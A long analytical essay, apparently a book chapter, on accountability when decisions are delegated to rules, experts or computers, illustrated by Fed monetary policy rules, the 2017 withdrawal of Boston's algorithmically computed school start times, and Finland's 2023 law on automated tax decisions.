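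Taylor's formula is a fixed-rule program in one line, but it still contains choices that better data alone cannot settle. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 4 per cent below its sustainable level, the formula gives an interest rate of 5 per cent. A well-known variant that doubles the weight on this output gap gives 3 per cent. Choosing between them depends partly on how the economy works and partly on how much one minds unemployment compared with inflation.

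The inputs leave room for discretion too. Nobody can observe the output gap directly, so economists estimate it and often revise their estimates years later. If the Fed's staff put the gap at −2 percent instead of −4 percent, Taylor's formula gives a rate one percentage point higher. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that the formula can give considerably different rates depending on whether it uses the figures available when the decision was made or the revised ones. A legislature that wrote the formula into law would still depend on whoever estimated the output gap.

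### The bill to make the Fed publish a rule

On 19 November 2015 the House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act, sponsored by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. DS News reported that the House Financial Services Committee had passed it by 33 votes to 25. Section 2 would have made the Fed describe its strategy or rule for adjusting interest rates and compare it with the Taylor rule, which the bill used as a reference. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would have checked whether the Fed's rule met the bill's requirements. According to Yellen, the auditor would have had to review monetary policy and report to Congress whenever the Fed changed its rule or departed from it.

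Yellen objected that following a simple rule would produce bad results. Even in the 1980s and 1990s, when the economy was calm and a rule should have worked well, the Fed's actual rate often differed widely from Taylor's. A rule also works poorly in deep recessions. If inflation is 1 per cent and output is 6 per cent below its sustainable level, Taylor's formula gives −0.5 per cent, but a central bank cannot push rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. The formula also has no term for the Fed's huge bond purchases after 2008. Yellen cited a study by Fed economists which estimated that if the Fed had followed Taylor's rule, unemployment in late 2015 would still have been above 6 per cent, rather than the actual rate of about 5 per cent.

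Her other objection was that the bill would bring Congress and its auditor into individual decisions while the Fed was still making them. Since the late 1970s, she wrote, Congress had set the goals and left the Fed to choose how to reach them.

Taylor, who supported the bill, answered her two days later in a post on his blog Economics One, *The Fed's Letter to Congress and the FORM Debate* (2015). He said that the Fed would choose its own rule and could change it or depart from it, as long as it explained why. He therefore considered the unemployment estimate irrelevant, because the Fed would not have had to follow his formula. He added that the estimate ignored the harm from earlier departures, including the unusually low rates of 2003–2005, which he believed had encouraged the risk-taking behind the financial crisis. He also pointed to a precedent from 1977, when Congress made the Fed report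 target ranges for the growth of the money supply. The Fed strongly objected at first, but Taylor thought the ranges helped it bring down inflation in the 1980s. Congress dropped the requirement in 2000 without replacing it.

Other supporters argued in the *Statement on Policy Rules Legislation* (2016) that a rule reduces uncertainty by letting the public know what the Fed is likely to do. A rule should also make the Fed easier to question. A committee of experts can give a plausible reason for almost any interest rate, and a member of Congress is in no position to argue. If the committee has said in advance how it will respond to inflation, the member can ask why it did something else.

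Taylor seems to be right that the bill would not have imposed his formula, although much of Yellen's letter warned of the damage from imposing it. Her point about timing is harder to dismiss, because if every departure from the rule set off an audit, the Fed would probably depart from it less often, even when it should. Taylor conceded that there might be other ways to make the Fed comply. Requiring the Fed to explain its decisions once a year would have kept most of the benefit he wanted with less of the pressure Yellen feared.

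The bill never became law. Even if it had, officials would still have set the rate, so the decision would not have been automated. The rule would have served as a standard for questioning them.

### Judges ask for reasons in Germany

The ECB began buying government bonds in March 2015 to raise inflation towards its target, and by 2020 it had spent more than two trillion euros. Some Germans challenged the programme in their Federal Constitutional Court. The European Union's top court had approved it in 2018, but on 5 May 2020 the German judges ruled by seven votes to one that both the ECB and the European court had exceeded their powers.

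The German court found that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the benefits of the purchases against side effects such as lower returns for savers and higher house prices. It did not find that the purchases had failed or that they amounted to illegal lending to governments. The judges reasoned that an independent central bank has weaker democratic legitimacy than a government, so courts must hold it strictly to the limited task the treaty gave it. They ordered the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB explained why the programme was proportionate.

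The ECB discussed the side effects at its June meeting and published an account of it. It also let the Bundesbank pass documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament. In July a large majority in parliament said it was satisfied. The Bundesbank kept buying bonds, and in 2021 the court rejected a request to order further action.

Critics of the judgment said that judges should not second-guess monetary policy, and that the European Union could not function if national courts overruled its top court. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany over the judgment, then dropped them. The judgment had a modest effect on accountability. It made experts give elected representatives reasons for a decision, but the ECB's purchases did not change, so it is difficult to disprove the claim that giving reasons was only a formality.

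### A president tries to remove a governor

The dispute in the United States is about control of the Federal Reserve. President Donald Trump has long accused the Fed of keeping interest rates too high for political reasons. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Less than 30 minutes later Trump posted that she must resign, and on 25 August he announced that he had fired her. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

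Cook denied the accusation and sued. In a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), she called the mortgage documents a pretext and said Trump wanted to remove her because she would not bow to pressure over interest rates. A district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place.

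The majority rejected Trump's claim that courts could not review his reasons. It said that "cause" must be substantial, because otherwise a president could use any past misstep as an excuse to remove a governor, and governors would vote with that in mind. It also held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that Trump had provided none of these in his social media post. The court did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether fraud before taking office would be sufficient cause, and it said that Trump could try again to remove her.

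Justice Clarence Thomas made the democratic argument against the Fed in his dissent, writing that the majority was defending an agency that uses executive power "free from accountability". He traced the Fed's design to President Woodrow Wilson, who thought Americans decided too much by voting and too little through experts. He also disputed the majority's history, since the early national banks did not officially set monetary policy. Thomas has a point about where the idea came from, but Congress, which is also elected, wrote the limits on dismissal, so the case is largely about which elected branch the experts should answer to.

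Trump tried again in October 2026, setting up a committee to investigate the allegations and ordering a closed hearing for early November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. All three members hold posts in his administration, including Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser. The hearing then moved to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyers had welcomed the chance to present the facts, but on 17 November they announced that she would not attend. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes their complaint that the panel was hiding "a predetermined decision". As of that date Cook was still a governor, her lawsuit was back in the district court, and no court had ruled on the facts.

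The other protections have held up so far, with some help from politicians. The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the department dropped the inquiry after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice to succeed Powell, Kevin Warsh. Warsh took over in May 2026, and in September the rate-setting committee raised interest rates under him, although Trump had wanted them lower.

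### Which conditions an AI system could meet

An AI system could meet some of the conditions for this kind of delegation at least as well as a committee does. A legislature could give it a goal, probably a more exact one than Congress gave the Fed, because the system's objective function would have to specify how to weigh inflation against unemployment. Members of Congress might be reluctant to vote on that weighting. The prospect of another term or a later job at a bank would not influence the system, and nobody could pressure it by threatening to investigate its personal finances. The legislature could also repeal the law that gave the system its power, provided the legislature kept enough people who knew how to set interest rates without the system.

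It is less clear that people would believe promises about inflation under such a system. In the time-inconsistency argument, a promise is believable because the government cannot easily reverse the delegation. If a minister could tell an engineer to change a coefficient before an election, the government would still be tempted to break its promise, and unions and firms would know it. The legislature would have to protect the people who maintain the system from dismissal, which would lead to disputes like the one over Cook.

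American law now makes that protection hard to provide. On the same day as the Cook ruling, the Supreme Court let Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The court treated the Fed differently because of its unusual history. A new agency running an AI system would have no such history, so the president could probably dismiss its heads at will. Congress might not be able to place the system inside the Fed either, because the court declined to say that the Fed could take on new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

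A fixed formula makes the reasons for a decision easier to see than any committee does, but the Taylor rule on its own would fail the German court's test because it has no term for savers or house prices. A more elaborate system could estimate the effects on both, but somebody would still have to defend the judgement that the benefits justified those effects.

Emergencies are harder to handle by rule. In 2008 the Fed had to do things that no simple rule covered, and even the FORM Act's supporters wanted the Fed to be free to depart from its rule. If a system set the rate, someone would need the power to override it, and that person would hold much of the discretion the system was supposed to replace. A learning system might do better than a formula, but there have been few crises of that size to train or test it on.

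Confirmation hearings, fixed terms and the right to answer an accusation would be pointless for a program because it has no position to lose. A legislature could keep them for a human board that voted on the interest rate the system proposed. The system would then support the board's decisions, much as the Fed's models do today.

Central banking is also unusually well suited to delegation. An interest rate applies to everyone, and the public can follow inflation and unemployment in monthly figures. A benefit office makes thousands of separate decisions about people whose circumstances differ, and a good average result does not help a claimant it has wrongly refused.

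## Boston's computed school timetable, withdrawn in 2017

A school timetable matters less than an interest rate, but it affects each family differently. In 2017 Boston's school district used a computer program to work out new start times for its 125 schools. The new timetable was far better than the old one by the measures the district had chosen. The superintendent withdrew it 16 days after the Boston School Committee voted for the change.

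The program was a decision-support tool. District officials chose its aims and picked a timetable from its results. The committee, whose seven members the mayor appoints, voted on the policy.

### Why start times decide the number of buses

A bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times, so a district that staggers its start times needs fewer buses. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that Boston spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport, and more per student than any other American district. The three worked at MIT and designed the program that computed Boston's timetable.

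Boston set its school start times in 1990, when it divided schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but nobody enforced this and most schools kept their original times. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, because puberty shifts the body clock and keeps them from falling asleep early. The times also favoured better-off families. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time, and poorer high school students were more likely to start before 7:30.

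Officials had wanted to change the school timetable for years, but nobody could say what a different one would cost because staff planned the bus routes by hand, which took weeks. The district held a public competition for a better method, and the MIT team won.

### How the program worked

The team first wrote software to plan bus routes for a fixed timetable:

1. It assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
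2. It links the stops into trips and produces several alternative sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
3. It picks one set for each school so that the whole city needs as few buses as possible.
4. It gives each bus an itinerary for the day.

The third step was the main advance. The best routes for one school may leave its buses on the wrong side of town when the next school needs them. In tests on invented districts, choosing between two sets of trips instead of having only one improved the results by 20 per cent.

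Choosing the start times as well makes the problem much larger, because each timetable has its own best routes. The researchers therefore estimated the cost by scoring pairs of trips to different schools. A pair scores −1 if a bus can begin the second trip as soon as it finishes the first, and the score rises steadily to 0 as the wait between trips approaches a set limit. If the limit is 30 minutes, a 10-minute wait scores −⅔. The program starts with any timetable and repeatedly improves the times of one or a few schools, keeping the rest fixed, until it finds no further improvement. This doesn't guarantee the best possible timetable, but in tests it came close.

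Buses were only one consideration. The objective function was a weighted sum:

total cost = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Each C measures how badly a timetable does on one aim, and each w is the weight of that aim. The district chose the measures and the weights. After consulting the public, it settled on four main aims, which it wanted to pursue fairly across the city: more high school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and lower transport costs, with the savings going to classrooms.

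None of the four aims was to avoid early starts for young children or to limit changes to schools' start times. The program could easily have limited changes, and the researchers list this among the possible aims they explored with the district.

### Three schools and two buses

In a hypothetical district, a high school and two elementary schools, Ash and Birch, each fill one bus. The district has only two buses, and each needs an hour between schools, so the three schools can't all start at 8:30. Officials are considering three timetables. Initially, they add 3 points to a timetable's score if the high school starts before 8:00 and 2 points for each elementary school that finishes after 4:00, as one starting at 9:30 would. They choose the timetable with the lowest total.

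| Timetable | High school | Ash | Birch | Original weights | Adding 2 points per school moved | Adding 3 points per elementary start before 8:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 8:30 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Ash early | 8:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | **0** | 4 | 3 |
| Birch late | 8:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 2 | 6 | **2** |

With the original weights, the best timetable sends Ash's children to school at 7:30. If officials add a penalty for changing a school's start time, the current timetable is best. If they instead add a penalty for early elementary starts, the best timetable has Birch's children finishing late. Each timetable is optimal for one set of weights, and more computing power could not determine which set the officials should use.

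### What the plan promised

Bertsimas and colleagues projected that the share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. They also projected that up to $18 million would be available for classrooms. The law professor Ellen Goodman puts the figure at up to $15 million a year in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). Boston never used the timetable, so these figures are all forecasts by its designers and the district.

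The racial figures depend on which students are counted. Across all ages, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Under the existing times, 39 per cent of white students started in that hour, the highest share of any group. For elementary schools alone, GBH (2017), a Boston public broadcaster, reported that 10 per cent of white students, 31 per cent of Black students and 27 per cent of Latino students started before 8:00. The plan would have raised each of these shares to just under half.

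The plan would have made the youngest children more equal by giving many more of them an early start. A white child's chance of an early start would have risen almost fivefold, and a Black child's by about half. The program can measure unfairness as the squared difference between two groups' average disadvantage, which is zero whether both groups do equally well or equally badly. Whether Black families with young children would have gained depends on how much an early start harms a six-year-old compared with a late finish.

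The gains would also have required new times at 105 of the 125 schools, or 84 per cent, according to NBC Boston.

### Sixteen days in December

The district had consulted people before the vote. Officials said in their slides for the committee, *Adjusting School Start Times* (Boston Public Schools, 2017), that they had engaged about 20,000 people, but more than half of that figure was website views. Some 300 people had attended 17 community events, and 6,365 parents and 2,102 school staff had answered a survey that asked them to rate start times from 7:00 to 9:30. The most popular range was 8:00 to 8:30, but parents disagreed even within a single school. One parent quoted in the slides suggested taking parents' preferences "largely off the table".

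The district more or less did that. The researchers had used the survey to give each timetable a satisfaction score, counting parents' answers twice as much as staff's. But raising the score slightly could require dozens of extra buses. Schools with more disadvantaged students also had lower response rates, so a timetable built on the survey would have favoured better-off families.

On 6 December the committee unanimously approved a policy that set the aims for this and future timetables. The district published each school's new start time, to take effect in September 2018. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15. Children could finish as early as 1:15, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*.

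Parents objected within days. The district's website suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and, as a last resort, a transfer to another school. WBUR (2017) pointed out on 9 December that the list did not include using the computer again to change an individual school's time.

On 13 December hundreds of parents packed a committee meeting, and about 80 people testified against the plan. Some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Tommy Chang, the superintendent, told a mostly white group of parents that the new times would be fairer, but protesters drowned out his attempts to reassure them. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. Five city councillors asked the committee to wait and come up with a better plan.

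Two days later the Associated Press (2017) reported that Chang was rethinking the plan and would settle the schedules by mid-January. By then the opponents included civil rights groups and the City Council president, Michelle Wu (Boston.com, *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*, 2017). On 22 December Chang cancelled the change for the coming year. He wrote in a letter that the shifts had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (Boston.com, *Read Boston superintendent’s letter on decision not to implement the new school*, 2017).

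There was no accountability gap in Boston. Voters elect the mayor and councillors, though not the school committee. Parents knew whom to blame, and Chang had to defend the plan in front of them. He later resigned, although it is hard to say how much the timetable contributed.

### The bus routes the city kept

The district had already started using the same team's routing software in the summer of 2017, with the old start times. The district's hand-made routes needed 650 buses, and the researchers found a solution with 530. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to smooth the transition. That saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. The district used the software again the following year, according to a paper by the team and district officials, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

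This is fairly strong evidence that Boston's parents did not object to computer planning as such. The routing software was at least as hard for a parent to follow as the software that planned the start times. But parents noticed the start times more, because a new start time could mean losing a job or a childcare place, while a new route might move a child's stop by a few streets. The district also took less than half of the available routing savings in the first year, but tried to bring in the new start times all at once.

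The word "algorithm" may still have made the protest angrier. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, thought so. Survey experiments are a better test of this than a few protest signs.

### An unfair status quo

Ito changed his mind about the protest. On the day of the withdrawal, he and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts published an article in the Boston Globe that criticised the plan and blamed the officials who set the program's aims. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the researchers later showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, in a school system where white families made up about 15 per cent. He came to think that the new schedule had been better for most people, and that families who liked it had probably followed the issue less closely.

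On this reading, a vocal minority defended a privilege, partly because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it already exists. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a way to detect this bias. Someone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad should consider a change in the opposite direction. If that would be bad too, they should explain why the present position is the best one. Most parents who opposed later high school starts would not have wanted high schools to open at 6:30 either, so they would have had to explain why the times set in 1990 were still right in 2017.

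Many of them could answer that the change itself would disrupt their lives, and Bostrom and Ord accept this as a legitimate reply. Families had arranged jobs and childcare around the old times, and some had probably chosen a school for its hours. The disruption would be temporary, though, so it is a better argument for changing the times slowly than for keeping the old ones forever.

The civil rights groups' opposition also counts against the minority reading. White parents may have been the loudest opponents, but the Boston branch of the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. The parents' group QUEST reproduced their statement that the decision was "not racially equitable". After the district agreed to reconsider, the NAACP and Lawyers' Committee's *Joint Statement on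 Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times* welcomed the delay for elementary schools but still supported later starts for high schools. That position is more specific than wanting to keep the existing start times, and it fits the figures for young children.

### Weights the public had not seen

Another explanation is that officials made political choices and presented them as a calculation. Bertsimas and colleagues write that such a program lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" rather than by the whims of special interests. The community had agreed, at most, on the aims of teenage health, fairness and lower costs, which most people favour until they learn what they would have to give up.

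Officials consulted the public at meetings, and the committee voted on the aims. However, Goodman argues in The Regulatory Review that the consultation did not explain how the changes would affect students' schedules, and that families had no chance to try out the model. Parents who said in the survey that 8:15 was a good time were not told that an extra point of satisfaction might cost millions of dollars, or that a later high school start could mean an earlier elementary school start. The public had some input into the aims, but the procedure that turned those aims into a 7:15 start at a particular school was closed to the people it affected.

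The Boston Globe later published a simulation that let readers change the weight given to cost, parents' preferences and student health. It would have been more useful in October 2017. Ito believes that people who understood the trade-offs would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole. Goodman is less sure, and thinks the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however well officials explained it. She also points out that a more stable timetable would have been less fair, so showing people the weights would have left them with a hard choice.

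### Too much, too soon

Perhaps any plan that moved 84 per cent of schools at nine months' notice would have failed, whoever drew it up. Boston's history gives some support to this. *Boston to Allow 10 Schools to Switch to Later Start Times* (Gewertz, 2007) reports that the committee unanimously approved a trial in which ten high schools could start between 7:45 and 8:30, when most started at 7:20. Ten years later, three-quarters of high school students still started before 8:00, so small experiments had been easy to approve without solving the problem.

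Other districts have faced the same choice. Nashville studied months of surveys and then settled on small changes, according to Axios' *MNPS moves back school start times* (2026). High schools there will start 20 minutes later, at 7:25, which is still more than an hour earlier than paediatricians recommend. But a large shift can pass. Louisville's board approved moving 20 elementary schools from 9:05 to 7:40, as Louisville Public Media (2023) reported. When the new system began that August, bus delays meant that some children did not get home until almost 10 p.m. on the first day of school.

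Boston's school committee has also acted despite protest, voting 6–1 in December 2026 to close three schools after more than two hours of objections (Adame, 2026, *Boston School Committee votes to close Charlestown High School despite backlash*). Closing a school is harsher than changing its start time, but it affects far fewer families at once. The 2017 plan gave people in almost every part of the city a reason to object in the same week.

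I think the size and speed of the change best explain the withdrawal, since they account for the timing of the protest, the range of people who joined it and the reason Chang gave. But they are hard to separate from the weights, because the plan moved so many schools partly because limiting change was not one of its main aims. The program needed only about half an hour to search for a timetable, so officials could have asked for one that moved no school by more than 45 minutes and shown the committee how that limit would affect the plan's other aims. The first reading instead explains why the old times survived afterwards. Once the protesters had won, no comparable campaign supported the families who would have gained from a gentler plan.

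The program did contribute to the conflict in one way, by allowing officials to consider a citywide change, which they could not do before. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) observed that the algorithm had made the choices stark, and that few parents had thought before about how high school start times affected teenagers' sleep.

### Start times since 2017

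Bertsimas and colleagues described the withdrawal as a delay that would let the district adjust the weights. The district never introduced a revised plan, but it later changed some start times, mainly to make the buses run better. By 2025 it had aligned almost all schools to 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, according to the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement*. Those are the three times from the 1990 policy. Under Mayor Michelle Wu, the city had also brought in new routing and tracking software from Zūm, and it reported that 94 per cent of morning buses arrived on time in March 2025.

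## Finland's automated tax decisions and the official who must answer for them

The main objection to Finland's automated tax decisions was about legality and accountability, and it applied even if the decisions were good. Boston's parents, by contrast, had objected to how a computed timetable would affect their mornings. The Finnish Tax Administration had been settling people's taxes by computer for years when, in 2019, an official who supervises the legality of government found the practice unlawful. Parliament had never authorised it, and when no official had considered a case, it was unclear who could be prosecuted if the decision broke the law. Ministries and parliament then spent more than three years working out how to make a person responsible for automated decisions.

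### Sixteen million decisions a year

The Finnish Tax Administration makes more than 16 million decisions a year. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), a bill on automated decisions in tax and customs, gives approximate figures for those that computers make alone:

| Type of decision | Decisions a year | Made entirely by computer | Share |
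|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 5.5 million | 5 million | 91% |
| Corporate income tax | 490,000 | 430,000 | 88% |
| Property tax | 2.2 million | over 2 million | 91% |
| Entries in tax registers | 150,000 | 60,000–70,000 | 40–47% |

About half of the 16 million decisions set the rate of tax withheld from people's pay or the amount of tax they must pay in advance. Computers do practically all the basic calculations for these decisions too.

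The system is a fixed-rule program, which the Tax Administration introduced in stages from 2005. For income tax it works roughly like this:

1. The system gathers what the taxpayer has declared and what third parties have reported.
2. Selection rules pick out cases for an official. A deduction may exceed a set amount, for example, or two figures may contradict each other.
3. An official examines those cases, and hears the taxpayer before departing substantially from what he or she declared.
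4. The system decides the rest from undisputed figures and the tax scales.

The government argued that the Tax Administration could not meet its legal deadlines without automation unless it hired a disproportionate number of staff, and that handling simple cases individually would not make decisions more accurate. The claim about accuracy is plausible for applying a tax scale to a salary. It is less obviously true of penalties, but parliament had already rewritten many of the penalty rules so that a fixed formula determines the amount and officials have less to weigh up. Because parliament had removed most of the discretion over late-filing fees, the Tax Administration could automate almost all of the nearly 300,000 it imposed in 2021.

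Nobody seems to have published an error rate for Finland's automated tax decisions. The nearest figures are for rectification claims, in which taxpayers ask for a decision to be corrected. People filed 76,758 of these about personal income tax in 2020, and by March 2022 they had won 73.5 per cent of them. Most claimants were asking for a deduction they had not claimed before, so a successful claim does not necessarily mean the system made a mistake. If every successful claim had corrected a mistake by the system, the mistakes would come to about 1 per cent of a year's decisions. The true rate could be lower, because this figure counts every successful claim as a mistake, or higher, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested.

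### An offence needs an offender

Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of their rights through an official's unlawful act or omission can demand that the official be punished and claim damages from the official or the public body. The criminal code covers even negligent breaches of official duty, unless they are petty. People seldom use these rights, so the rule probably works mainly as a deterrent, giving officials a reason to read the file before issuing a refusal they might have to defend in court.

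A court can find an official careless if he refuses a deduction without reading the taxpayer's receipts. When a program refuses the deduction, the problem of many hands is harder than usual, because a criminal court has to find one person at fault, and everyone who helped build or approve the program may have done their own part properly.

Finnish authorities first tried one of the remedies that Bovens lists, holding the person at the top answerable for everyone. The Tax Administration's internal rules gave each process an "owner" who was supposed to be responsible for it. A 2019 government bill would have made an agency's director general personally liable for each automated decision, which meant answering for millions of decisions he or she had never seen. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as artificial because it cut the link between liability and what an official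 had done.

Taxpayers could still appeal or claim damages from the state, so some accountability remained, but there was no longer an individual who could be punished. Many countries do without that for ordinary administrative mistakes. In Britain, for instance, responsibility lies mainly with the minister. A Finnish lawyer would reply that the constitution gives citizens this protection, and that an agency has no power to remove it by automating its decisions.

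### The complaints, the ombudsman and the committee

*Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Hirvonen, 2022) traces the tax case to complaints about incorrect decisions. In one complaint, the records contradicted each other about the type of tax a person owed, and a series of automatic requests for information did not resolve this. The system then charged the taxpayer for tax already paid, and added a 20 per cent increase and a late-payment charge. The taxpayer got the charge cancelled through a rectification claim.

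In the Finnish chapter of a report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, the legal scholars Sofia Heikkonen, Ida Koivisto and Riikka Koulu instead describe an inquiry that the ombudsman's office opened on its own initiative in 2018. The office issued three decisions about the Tax Administration in November 2019, so the two accounts may cover different parts of the same affair.

Maija Sakslin, a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, issued the decisions. Parliament elects the ombudsman and the deputies to check that authorities obey the law. On 20 November 2019 she found the automated procedure unlawful because it had no proper and precise basis in legislation that took account of good administration, legal protection and officials' liability. She also thought the Tax Administration explained its decisions too little, and she could not tell how the system had used the additional information taxpayers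 sent when asked. The internal rules on process owners were too vague to show who would be criminally liable for what, and criminal law must make that clear in advance.

The press concentrated on the errors, with one headline about the taxman's robot taking too much money from people. But fixing the errors would not have answered Sakslin's objection, because even an error-free program would have lacked a legal basis. In a statement to the Ministry of Finance, Sakslin (2022) recalled finding it regrettable that the Tax Administration had introduced the procedure so widely without first studying it properly.

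In 2018, a year before her decision, the Constitutional Law Committee reviewed a bill on personal data in immigration cases and said that the government needed to look into general legislation on automated decisions. The committee's members are members of parliament who check bills against the constitution, and its opinion is usually decisive because Finland has no constitutional court. In 2019 it repeated this call more urgently and told the government to stop proposing separate rules for one agency at a time. The Chancellor of Justice, who also supervises legality, opened an inquiry that year into Kela, the social insurance institution.

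An ombudsman cannot annul a tax decision or switch off a system, and the figures for 2021 show that automation continued on the same scale. Unlike Boston, which could keep its old timetable for another year, Finland could not have gone back to assessing five million people by hand.

The government sent parliament a general bill in September 2022. The Constitutional Law Committee accepted most of the rules on when authorities may automate decisions, but found the rules on running the systems needlessly obscure and technocratic. It demanded that many provisions be rewritten, simplified or dropped before the bill could pass as an ordinary law. The Act took effect on 1 May 2023 and, as Heikkonen and her colleagues point out, largely made existing practice lawful. But elected representatives, rather than the agencies themselves, had now decided when a computer may settle a citizen's case.

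### What an authority may automate

The rules are in two statutes. A new chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act sets the conditions for an automated decision:

- The authority must choose and decide the cases by processing rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the law (section 53e).
- The case must contain nothing that needs individual consideration, unless an official has already assessed that part of it (also section 53e).
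- A private individual must be able to ask the authority to reconsider, free of charge. This condition does not apply if the decision gives the person what they asked for and does not concern another party's claim (section 53f).
- The decision must state that it was automated (section 53g).

In the invented housing benefit claim from the start, a computer would be allowed to check whether the woman's balance exceeds €10,000. An official would have to decide whether €6,000 of her €14,000 really belongs to her father, because that depends on the circumstances. The system could then calculate the result and issue the decision. If the people who wrote the rules forgot that someone might hold a relative's money, the system would refuse her claim automatically, and she would have to ask for an official to look at it.

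The ban on automating discretion therefore depends on someone noticing in advance where discretion is needed. The report for the Nordic Council of Ministers calls this "meta-consideration" and notes that it is itself a form of discretion. The authority that wants to automate also makes this judgement, and it has an interest in finding that most of its work is routine.

The Act does not allow learning systems to make automated decisions, even if they are more accurate than written rules, because patterns extracted from old cases are not rules that someone derived from the law. The exclusion follows partly from Section 118. Officials can read a written rule and find out who approved it, so they can identify the person who got it wrong. They cannot do this when a model has learned to refuse claims from people who move house often, because nobody decided that it should.

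An authority may still use a learning system to advise an official, and the Act has no rules for that. It covers a program that applies an age limit, but not a model that flags people to officials for suspected fraud, although the model can do far more damage. The Act probably would not have covered the risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where officials also took part in the decisions. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

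### Who approves the system

A new chapter of the Information Management Act sets out what an authority must do before and after it starts using an automated system. It has to document the processing rules and make sure they are lawful, test the system, control its quality and risks, correct errors, and tell the public that it uses automation. It must also make a formal written decision to deploy the system. The decision has to include the processing rules, test reports, risk management plan, and method for finding and correcting errors, and state who is responsible for which part. The Finnish Employment Fund made such a decision in June 2023.

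Finnish law addresses the absence of a deciding official by moving liability from the individual refusal to the work that produced it. A person who wrote a faulty rule or skipped a test can be held responsible for that mistake. In Bovens's terms, Finland holds each individual answerable for their own contribution, which is the approach that automation makes hardest.

Holding one official responsible for automated decisions may not always work, because Finnish law does not recognise shared liability among officials. Prosecutors need to find one person whose act or omission was unlawful. Suppose one official writes a slightly ambiguous rule, a supplier interprets it in the usual way, and a tester tries only ordinary cases. The resulting refusals may be unlawful even though nobody did anything bad enough to punish. Good records would show what each person did, but prosecutors still couldn't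 combine three small lapses into one offence.

The authority can decide to deploy a system without outside approval. An information management board can examine the documentation, but it is not a judicial body and has very limited power to issue binding orders. The first drafts would have let the board review the decision to start automating and assess systems in use, but the drafters removed some of these powers. The board had asked for more time because the extra work would need more staff, but its request was largely ignored in the final timetable.

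### Getting a person to reconsider

A citizen can't insist that an official make the first decision, but can file a rectification claim afterwards. Under the general Act, a human official has to decide that claim. The citizen can then appeal to an administrative court and, in some cases, to the Supreme Administrative Court.

Taxpayers can wait a long time for an official to review their claim. According to the Finnish Government, 61 per cent of the personal income tax claims that the tax authorities decided in January and February 2022 had taken six months or less, compared with 5 per cent of the property tax claims. More than a third of the property tax claims had taken over a year. A right to human review is less useful to someone who has to pay in the meantime, although taxpayers can ask for collection to be suspended.

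The government used the delays to justify an exception. Since January 2024 a separate law has let the Tax Administration decide some rectification claims automatically, if they contain nothing that needs individual consideration. The system can accept a claim in full, or cancel an assessment so that it can be done again, but it cannot reject a claim. Claims that the Tax Administration does not accept in full go to the tax adjustment board. This division is sensible because a wrongful automated rejection would leave the taxpayer with two refusals that no official had considered, whereas a wrongful acceptance costs the state money.

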